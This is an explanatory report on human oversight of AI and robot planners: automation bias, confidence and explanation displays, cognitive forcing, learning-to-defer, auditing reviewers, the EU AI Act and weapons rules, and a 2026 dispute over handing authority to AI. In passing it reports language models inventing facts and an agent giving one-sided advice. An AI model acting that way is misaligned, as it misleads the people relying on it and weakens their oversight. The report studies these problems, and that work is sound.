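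A team's satisfaction is not a reliable sign that the plan is efficient. In another experiment in the same paper, with 18 people, Gombolay and colleagues compared schedules that took about the same time but gave participants different tasks and different amounts of work. When people got the tasks they preferred and stayed busy, they felt more strongly that the team had finished in the least possible time. If a supervisor had asked them whether the robot's schedule was efficient, their answers would have partly reflected how much they enjoyed it.

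### How far a short experiment can go

Participants in the assembly experiments were mostly students and young professionals, and no robot was threatening their jobs. Each session in the 2015 experiment lasted 90 minutes. Someone who works under a robot's schedule for years might tire of having no say, or might learn to assign tasks nearly as well as the robot and resent its mistakes. People's preference for giving up control is therefore less likely to carry over to a factory than the finding that software can plan faster than people.

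Longer studies could settle some of this, but they are scarce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies of people working with robots or software agents, published between 2007 and 2024. They found much less research on how teams form or improve over the long term than on how teams assign roles and coordinate.

People in a working team have a history with each other that strangers in a laboratory lack. They know who is usually right about cables and who tends to object to everything, which should help them decide whose warning to take seriously. But their managers also write their performance reviews. Someone who would tell a fellow student in an experiment that the robot is wrong may keep quiet as a junior planner once her manager has approved the robot's schedule.

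## Presenting a proposal so that people can judge it

A junior planner who doubts the robot's schedule will find it easier to speak up if she can point to a specific mistake. Whether she finds one depends partly on what the robot shows her with the schedule. It could show a confidence estimate, an explanation of its choice, alternative schedules or arguments against its own schedule. It could also wait to show the schedule until she has made her own judgement.

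Each of these designs takes time, and a design that makes people reject more bad proposals may also make them reject more good ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies of software advisers. One experiment used a robot, which people saw on a screen.

### Stated confidence

A confidence figure is quick to read, and is helpful if it is lower when the machine is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to work with a software adviser. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the software was about as accurate as people.

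The software's raw confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy on the reviews, so the researchers first adjusted it using other reviews. In each set of 50 reviews, the software was then right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about and 18 of the other 25. Because seven of its eight mistakes were in the less confident half, people could use the adjusted confidence to decide which answers to check more closely.

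People who saw the recommendation and the confidence figure did better on all three tasks than the software or unaided people. On beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the software and 82% for unaided people. But no group in the main experiment saw the recommendation without the figure, so it is unclear how much the figure contributed.

Showing people a fairly accurate confidence figure can still make their judgments worse. In the fact-checking research by Jain and colleagues, some people saw the software's verdict on a sentence together with its confidence. On the sentences with the lowest confidence, they did significantly worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong. People who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse than unaided people, but the difference between the two displays could be chance.

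A solver's confidence in a schedule covers only what is in its model, and the model in the three-task example left out the narrow gap. Reporting how many of the last 50 schedules finished on time would probably be more useful than reporting the solver's confidence, but this suggestion is untested.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is harder to compute how certain a language model is than it was for older predictive software. They also note that language models often write in the same confident tone whether they are right or wrong.

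### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Other people in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues also saw explanations of the software's answers. For reviews, the software highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer, and for logic questions people saw a short written argument. The explanations tended to make people more accurate when the software was right, because they accepted its answer more often. For the same reason, explaining only the recommended answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when the software was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence figure alone.

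Book reviews were partly an exception. The explanation raised accuracy on them by about 5% when the software was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

People nevertheless liked explanations. On logic questions, 63% called the software's help useful when it came with explanations that adapted to its confidence, compared with 45% when they saw only the confidence figure.

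Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a case in which explanations did help. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

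The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it reduced this over-reliance in large mazes, which were tiring to solve by eye. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it step by step. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance.

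Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. If so, a designer can reduce over-reliance by making suggestions easier to check, without having to change anyone's attitude to machines. But every wrong suggestion in their experiments came with an explanation that exposed the mistake, and a language model could give a fluent reason that hides its mistake.

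An evacuation experiment shows what can happen when people cannot check the reason for a proposal. In 2020 Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, put people in a virtual office with a simulated robot that first led them to a meeting room by a roundabout route. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran toward one exit while the robot pointed to the other, which was equally far away.

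| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Asks people to follow | 22% |
| ... because it is a robot | 25% |
| ... because it is an emergency robot | 32% |
| ... because it knows the closest exit | 44% |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than no message, so the experiment does not establish that an empty reason works. Another limitation is that the group that got no message came from an earlier experiment. More worryingly, the most persuasive reason was misleading, since the robot's exit was no closer than the crowd's, and nobody could check this with a countdown running. Following the robot was not a mistake here because both exits were equally good, but the same message would presumably have been just as persuasive if the robot had been pointing toward the fire.

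Nayyar and colleagues also tried a much longer message about the robot's camera and knowledge of the building. It persuaded no more people than the short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. They postponed plans to repeat the work with physical robots because of the pandemic.

Jain and colleagues compared giving people no help with nine ways of showing them the software's work. On the sentences where the software's confidence was lowest, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided people. This display raised accuracy when the software's hidden verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Also showing the software's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less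 accurate than unaided people when it was wrong.

In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at fact-checking, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. A display that helps new staff may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

### Testing the principle on a schedule

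These results suggest that an explanation helps people judge a proposal if the explanation would look different for a bad proposal than for a good one, and if checking it is easier than doing the task. The highlighted route in a large maze met both conditions. The robot's claim to know the closest exit met neither, because the robot could make the claim anywhere and nobody had time to check.

Suppose four out of five of a robot's schedules are workable, and the robot explains each one by saying that no other plan finishes earlier. Because it gives this explanation whether or not the schedule is workable, a planner who reads it should still think there is an 80% chance that the schedule will work.

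Now suppose the robot lists the assumptions that matter most, and that checking them exposes 80% of the unworkable schedules but wrongly flags 5% of the workable ones. If a schedule passes the check, the odds that it is workable are 4 × 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 19 to 1, so the planner can be 95% sure of it.

A solver can find which assumptions matter by changing one number at a time and solving the problem again. In the three-task example, the solver proposed that the human do A while the robot does B and C.

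| Assumption | Time in the model | Another plan is better if it takes more than |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does C | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Robot does B | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Human does A | 4 hours | 8 hours |

The estimate for A could be badly wrong without changing the best plan, so nobody needs to spend time on it. The estimates for B and C can be off by only an hour before the best plan changes. A fitter who reads that the robot will thread a cable in three hours can look at the gap and the gripper and reject the plan in less than a minute.

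A schedule with 500 tasks rests on thousands of assumptions, so this list would have to include only the few that could most easily change the plan. The robot also can't list a fact that nobody put into the model, such as a delivery that will block the floor at noon. At best it can report that its model covers working times and skills but not access to the floor. These ideas follow from the experiments, none of which tested them on a schedule.

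### Several options and the case against

Offering people a single plan encourages them to look for reasons to accept it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises designs that explain only the machine's own decision, and proposes support built around the hypotheses a person is considering. In a planning team, people would ask the robot for the arguments for and against each of two schedules instead of asking it to justify the one it recommends. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a related approach, in which people get the explanation without the recommendation and have to draw the conclusion themselves.

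Experiments with two-sided advice have been disappointing so far. Bansal and colleagues gave some people arguments for the software's first and second choices, and others an argument for the first choice only. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. An earlier pilot study may explain this result, since people who saw both arguments followed wrong recommendations less often but also gained less from right ones.

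The researchers then had the software present arguments for both answers only when its confidence was low. People agreed with its recommendations less often in those cases, as intended, but doubting a recommendation doesn't tell a person what the right answer is, and accuracy still didn't improve significantly.

Jain and colleagues tried a stronger version in which people saw a full argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Seeing both arguments didn't help people when the software's verdict was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and the researchers suggest that people may have ignored the arguments.

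A capable writer can make a case against almost anything. For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote a supporting argument for every wrong answer. If a robot always argues against its own schedule, the planner learns nothing from the fact that it objects, and she may reject good plans because the objections sound clever. An objection that she can check, such as "the robot has never threaded a cable through a gap this narrow", is more useful.

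Showing several schedules may work better than giving several arguments, provided the schedules differ on the assumption that is in doubt. If the robot shows the 6-hour plan beside the 7-hour plan in which the human does C, the planner can see that the shorter plan saves an hour by assuming the robot can thread the cable, which is doubtful. Ten variations that all give C to the robot would take longer to read and wouldn't show her this. Whether planners would catch more mistakes this way is untested.

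### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing the task so that people have to think before they see or accept the machine's answer. Doctors used the idea before AI researchers did, for example in checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In the standard experiment with AI, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

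Some people saw the machine's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers first analysed the three designs together, then compared them and found no significant differences. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient. The figures in the last row are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

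| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. That is a real improvement, but people given forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points, since people also rejected some good advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

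Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong. With these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the advice is right, so it breaks even when the machine is wrong about 21% of the time. If the machine were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing would lower accuracy by about 2.6 points. The 5-point loss is too uncertain to rely on these exact numbers, but a forcing design that helps with a mediocre machine can lower accuracy when the company installs a better one.

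Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked and trusted the designs less when they protected people better from wrong advice. The dislike was fairly mild. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that was not significant. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

The benefit also varied with *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who chose the best possible replacement from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier job of finding the right ingredient, so the benefit was not limited to high scorers.

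### Newer tests of cognitive forcing

The best recent support comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026). At one Chinese university, 240 trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. Some trainees answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, some saw it first and some had no AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

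When the advice was misleading, trainees who had answered first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% of those who saw the advice first. They also copied both the wrong plan and the wrong reason much less often (25.8% compared with 46.8%). When the advice was good, the two groups' accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount (65.2% and 66.2%).

Answering first may protect people from bad advice with almost no loss on good advice, but the confidence interval for good advice also allows a loss of about ten points. If an adviser were right 90% of the time, a loss of only 1.8 points on its good advice would cancel out a gain of 16.2 points on its mistakes. The experiment was far too small to rule out a loss of that size. It is therefore strong evidence for answering first when bad advice is common, but much weaker evidence when bad advice is rare.

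*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to planning teams because its 214 participants judged plans. An AI wrote a step-by-step plan for a writing task and a draft based on that plan. Three of the five plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step. After a first look at the plan, one group had to identify an assumption behind it, another had to consider what would happen if its most important step failed or changed, and a third did both. A fourth group only clicked a button to proceed.

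People asked about assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed plans than people asked to consider a failed step, but neither group differed significantly from those who just clicked the button. When the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the question about assumptions was associated with *less* accurate feedback than no question. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add either question to a planning tool, although, according to the paper's summary, asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. Participants found the question about a failed step more helpful.

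Other attempts have failed more clearly. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. People with a low need for cognition benefited least. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who stop paying attention when a system interrupts too often.

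In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), thirty-four people wrote answers to questions about staff benefits with help from a language model that sometimes invented facts. The forcing designs improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from invented facts. People often wrote a correct answer of their own and then added the model's answer to it, even when the two conflicted, a problem that yes-or-no tasks can't reveal.

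A planner could do the same thing with a schedule, keeping her own assignments and adding the robot's until two people are booked for one job. Asking her to write a complete schedule first would also use up most of the time the robot saves. A quicker option, which none of these experiments tested, would be to have her write down two or three requirements that any workable plan must meet, such as the noon delivery, before she opens the robot's proposal.

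### How the machine should advise

A language model can also follow rules about how it gives advice. Three rules seem worth trying, partly because analysts in one trial usually adopted whichever method their agent favoured.

The machine should state what its model leaves out. A note such as "This schedule ignores deliveries" takes a second to read and shows the shift manager that she has information the robot lacks. A standard warning that the plan may contain errors doesn't help her tell a good plan from a bad one, because it would appear on every plan.

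The machine should also say what it is unsure about. "I have no record of how long the robot takes on C" is more useful to a planner than "I'm 80% confident" because it shows her what to check. The machine should include these statements only when they could change the decision, or people will learn to skip them.

Finally, the machine should separate its preferences from its findings. For example, it may find that the 6-hour plan finishes before the 7-hour plan in its model. If it recommends the faster plan, it should say that it considers the saved hour worth the risk of a stuck robot, because the manager may disagree. If several methods are defensible, the machine should say so before it recommends one, so that people don't mistake its choice for a finding.

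These rules are plausible but have not been tested together. The closest evidence, from the question about assumptions that Ghosh and colleagues tried, is not encouraging. However, their participants had to guess the assumptions, which a machine following these rules would state.

### What developers ask of their models

Two AI companies have published general rules that overlap with these. In its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to be honest, say when they are uncertain and consider the intent behind a person's instructions.

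Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should act and why. Under it, Claude should express no more or less confidence than it has and volunteer information that a user would want. Claude should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage people to think for themselves.

Both companies therefore support saying when a model is unsure, and Anthropic's wording comes close to separating a model's preferences from its findings. It is harder for a general rule to ensure that a model states what it left out, because even an honest model can only mention gaps it has noticed. Following a person's intent can also conflict with showing alternatives. A manager who asks for one schedule may want only one, and a model that adds two more and an objection could be ignoring her instructions or helping her avoid a mistake.

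Neither document shows how a model behaves in practice. The analysts' agent was a Claude model, but it was following the researchers' instructions, so its one-sided advice is not a fair test of the constitution. The rules also don't help a team whose schedule comes from a conventional solver such as Tercio, because the people who build the screen decide whether a planner sees the robot's assumptions or only its finishing time.

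## Deciding which decisions stay with people

A planner who can see a robot's assumptions still needs the authority to stop its plan and enough time to find out whether she should. Both depend on how her organisation divides decisions between her and the robot.

### Choosing, approving, vetoing and undoing

A robot can offer several plans for a person to choose from, or propose one plan and wait for approval. It can also announce a plan and go ahead unless somebody vetoes it, or act first and report afterwards.

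| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Time a real veto needs | Information a real veto needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chooses among options | Nothing happens | Enough to compare the options and think of a missing one | How the options differ and what they all assume |
| Robot acts on approval | Nothing happens | Enough to check the plan before the delay becomes costly | The assumptions that could change the plan |
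| Robot acts unless vetoed | The plan goes ahead | Enough to notice the plan, check it and respond before the deadline | The same assumptions, and the deadline |
| Robot acts and reports | The plan has already gone ahead | Enough to find a mistake while someone can still undo it | What the robot changed and how to reverse it |

Choosing from a list gives a person less control than it seems to, because the robot decides what goes on the list. Suppose that in the three-task example, the robot offers the 6-hour plan and two 9-hour plans, and in all of them it threads the cable. Whichever plan the planner chooses will fail, however long she compares them. She has to notice that no plan gives the cable to the human, and she has to be free to reject all three.

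When a robot waits for approval, the planner can in principle take as long as she needs. But if six people stand idle while she checks for ten minutes, the team loses a combined hour of work, and she will feel pressure to approve. Approval works best when the team has something else to do while they wait.

A person can veto a robot's plan only before the robot acts on it. Suppose a supervisor looks at the screen every five minutes and needs another five to check a plan and respond. She can always meet a ten-minute deadline, but she can meet a five-minute one only if she happens to look the moment the plan appears. The number of plans also matters. If the robot announces 20 plans an hour and each takes four minutes to check, she has 80 minutes of checking every hour and can't keep up, however long the deadlines are.

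Requiring a person's approval and giving her a veto should lead to the same decisions as long as she responds in time. When she doesn't, a robot that needs approval holds back its good plans, while a robot that acts unless vetoed carries out its bad ones. If 95% of the plans are good, approval is the better arrangement when a bad plan does more than 19 times (0.95 ÷ 0.05) as much harm as holding back a good one. If holding back a good plan loses ten minutes, approval is better when a bad plan would lose more than about three hours. A schedule that might waste an hour could therefore go ahead by default, but a lift that might drop a load on someone should wait for approval.

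A robot can act first and report afterwards when its decision is easy to reverse. If it swaps two of next week's shifts, the manager has days to swap them back. A report comes too late to help if the robot has already drilled a hole in the wrong place. The manager might also miss the shift swap if the report lists 200 changes and doesn't mark the important ones.

One robot can work under several of these arrangements, depending on the decision. Participants in the assembly experiments were happy to let a robot assign all the work, but that doesn't show they could have stopped a bad plan in time.

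### Letting the machine pass cases on

A person can also review only some of the decisions. In *learning to defer*, a machine decides some cases alone and passes the others to a person, so here it is the machine that defers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train such a system from past cases that include the expert's own decisions. One part, the classifier, gives answers, and another, the rejector, decides whether to pass a case on. The ideal rule is simple when all mistakes are equally bad:

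pass the case on if P(person is right on this case) > P(machine is right on this case)

Suppose a robot and a supervisor judge whether three kinds of load are safe to lift.

| Load | Robot's chance of being right | Supervisor's chance of being right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pallet | 98% | 90% | Robot |
| Crate with a worn strap | 70% | 85% | Supervisor |
| Bent steel frame | 60% | 55% | Robot |

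If the three kinds are equally common, this division gives the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 76% for the robot alone and 77% for the supervisor alone. A simpler system that sent the supervisor every case where the robot's chance of being right is below 75% would be right only 79% of the time, because it would also send her the steel frames, which she judges even less accurately than the robot does.

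The robot keeps the steel frame case because 60% is better than 55%, but a team that can send someone to measure the frame shouldn't settle for either answer.

Training a system to follow the rule is difficult because a count of the team's mistakes gives little guidance on how to improve. Mozannar and Sontag use a substitute measure that is easier to minimise, and prove that it is *consistent*, which roughly means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the substitute also minimises the team's mistakes. The proof assumes that new cases resemble the old ones and that the expert performs as before, which may not be true at work.

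The supervisor's skill can change. If she gets out of practice and falls from 85% to 65% on worn straps, the system will keep sending her crates that the robot would now judge better. An improvement is harder to detect. If she rises from 55% to 75% on steel frames, the robot will keep judging those crates itself, and nobody will find out that she has improved because she never sees them. Sending her a random sample of the robot's cases would reveal this, but it would take some of her time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes.

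Unfamiliar cases are more dangerous because both estimates come from past experience. The robot might estimate a 95% chance that it is right about a load in a new type of sling when the real chance is 50%. It would then keep the case just when the team most needs a person to look at it.

The system can also overload the person it relies on. Suppose 40 crates with worn straps arrive in one shift, and the supervisor is right about 85% of the first 20 but only 65% of the rest as she tires. She gets 30 right on average if she judges them all, while the team gets 31 right if the robot takes over after the first 20.

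*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds this into the system. Its program counts the cases it has sent to the person and uses that count when assigning each new case. It also keeps the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. The count in the published formula can rise but never fall, so the program would not account for a lunch break.

### Testing the human check

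All these arrangements depend on people catching mistakes, and an organisation can measure how often they do. It needs to record what the robot proposed, what the reviewer decided and how long the review took, and to find out which decisions were right.

Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 yes-or-no proposals and override 60. An independent inspector finds that 36 of those overrides were right. The inspector also examines a random 200 of the 940 proposals that reviewers accepted and finds ten mistakes, which suggests about 47 mistakes among all 940.

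| | Robot right | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted | 893 | 47 |
| Reviewer overrode | 24 | 36 |

The reviewers corrected 36 mistakes and introduced 24, which raised the number of right decisions from 917 to 929. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a human check improves decisions whenever more than half of the overrides are right. But the reviewers caught only 36 of about 83 mistakes, or 43%, which the company could not have learned from the overrides alone. With a sample of 200, the true share caught could plausibly be between about 30% and 61%.

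If each review takes five minutes, the company spends 83 hours to get 12 more decisions right, or about seven hours for each. That would be justified for crane lifts but far too long for parking spaces.

The inspector should judge each case without seeing the robot's proposal, because the proposal could influence the inspector too. Overrides also need inspection because people often can't see what would have happened without them. If a reviewer stops a lift, nobody finds out whether it would have been safe.

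Review times are useful but easy to misread. Someone who approves a 55-page court file in 20 seconds can't have read it. But the staff on the simulated labour ward usually answered within a few seconds of the robot finishing its advice and still rejected most of the bad proposals. A more revealing check is whether reviewers take longer over hard cases, and whether they catch fewer mistakes when they hurry.

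A very reliable robot makes too few mistakes for this kind of audit. If it is wrong once in 200 proposals, 1,000 reviews will contain about five errors. The company can instead plant bad proposals and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as it removes any they miss before anyone acts on them. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones, because a reviewer who notices every occupied room may still miss a schedule based on last year's working times.

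### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*). The companies that supply these systems must enable overseers to understand the systems' limits and interpret their output. Overseers must also be able to reject or reverse that output and stop the system safely.

Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. This requirement is modest, and the evidence suggests that awareness alone achieves little. In Skitka's flight experiments, reminders to verify had little effect, though training about the errors helped somewhat.

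*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also argues that authorities may struggle to enforce a duty to enable awareness. An inspector can check whether a manual mentions automation bias, but not whether a tired reviewer has it in mind. Inspectors could more easily check the share of mistakes that reviewers catch.

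The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Separate checks matter because in Skitka's experiments a second person working alongside the first made no significant difference. National or EU lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider a double check disproportionate, although a false match could do great harm in these areas.

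None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, a standard on quality management had appeared that month, but the rest were still in development.

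Annex III covers software that assigns work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A scheduler that only considers which tasks are ready may fall outside it. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore use an older scheduler for years without having to meet Article 14.

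Many physical robots will probably come under separate rules, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### Human judgement over weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. The US Defense Department reissued its own rule, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

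A commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where and when to use a weapon and against which kinds of target, so a person need not approve every shot. The directive is therefore compatible with a weapon that acts unless somebody vetoes it, and even with one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

People can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

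Some members of Congress want a firmer guarantee in law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. The Arms Control Association then published *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) in July. A panel's approval does not make a provision law, and "human authority" could mean anything from approving each shot to approving a whole mission.

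Keeping a person in charge also doesn't prevent all tragic mistakes. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay that opens with his Ranger platoon's long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. As the title shows, he doesn't think people are infallible.

### Can people do the oversight?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that rules like these often assign people a job they can't do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight the policies call for. He argues that such policies can also do harm by creating a false sense of security and letting vendors and agencies avoid accountability. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he points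 to workload as part of the problem, since overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Green would put the main responsibility on institutions. Before a government agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

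Green's pessimism fits some experiments better than others. People judging hotel reviews overrode right advice about as often as wrong advice, so their oversight was nearly worthless. But the doctors and nurses on the simulated ward rejected about seven in eight of the robot's bad proposals. Green's plan allows for this difference, since an agency could keep human review for tasks where it had evidence that review worked.

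Defenders of human oversight can also reply that an institution approves a system in advance, so it can't notice that a particular room became occupied this morning. Somebody on the ward still has to be able to reject the assignment. Institutional review also relies on people, who may defer to a vendor's impressive test results just as a planner defers to a robot. These are good reasons to combine the two kinds of oversight, but they don't justify requiring a human signature without evidence that the signer catches mistakes.

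Green's proposal is for governments, and the public doesn't vote on a private company's scheduling software. A company could still adopt his demand for evidence. Before relying on its reviewers to catch mistakes, it could measure how many they catch.

### Who takes the blame

A person who had little chance of preventing a mistake may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen accidentally or intentionally, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

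*Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about Elish's idea, applies it to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car. The Uber car was driving itself in Arizona in 2018 when it hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety culture.

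This case supports Elish only in part, because the driver was also at fault. Operators can be negligent, and if nobody had to answer for approving a bad plan, reviewers would have less reason to check. But a person who watches a car drive itself for hours will predictably stop paying attention, and the company decided to depend on the driver's attention.

A fairer approach is to match responsibility to control. If a supervisor reads a wind warning and approves the lift anyway, she should answer for it. If her manager gives her 80 minutes of checking to do every hour, he should answer for the plans she couldn't check. The developer should answer for a screen that hid the warning. Records of review times would help separate these cases, since they could show that she had only 40 seconds to examine a plan.

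Blame also affects how people review a machine's plans. A cautious reviewer will approve almost everything if her company investigates only overrides that turn out badly, and will reject many good plans if it investigates only bad approvals. Investigating a random sample of approvals and overrides gives her less reason to favor either one.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority to hand over to AI systems. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI systems, and in many cases should.

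The article also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

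Other executives defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the article had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task, Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He opposes letting AI govern and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes.

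Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) reports that the CEO thinks giving AI more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software will often be desirable and save many lives. But he also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, for instance to limit how far AI can develop more powerful AI by itself.

Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without making their products any different. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

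His earlier remark about life-critical cases is compatible with this distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. The distinction is useful. If a robot is more accurate than a supervisor at judging loads, that is a good reason to let it judge them. But accuracy doesn't give a machine the right to set taxes, because people disagree about what taxes should achieve, and settling that disagreement is part of governing themselves.

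Many decisions involve both a task and a choice about priorities. A program that assigns hospital beds, for example, also determines which patients wait. A hospital could let the program assign the beds and still have people decide which patients should come first.
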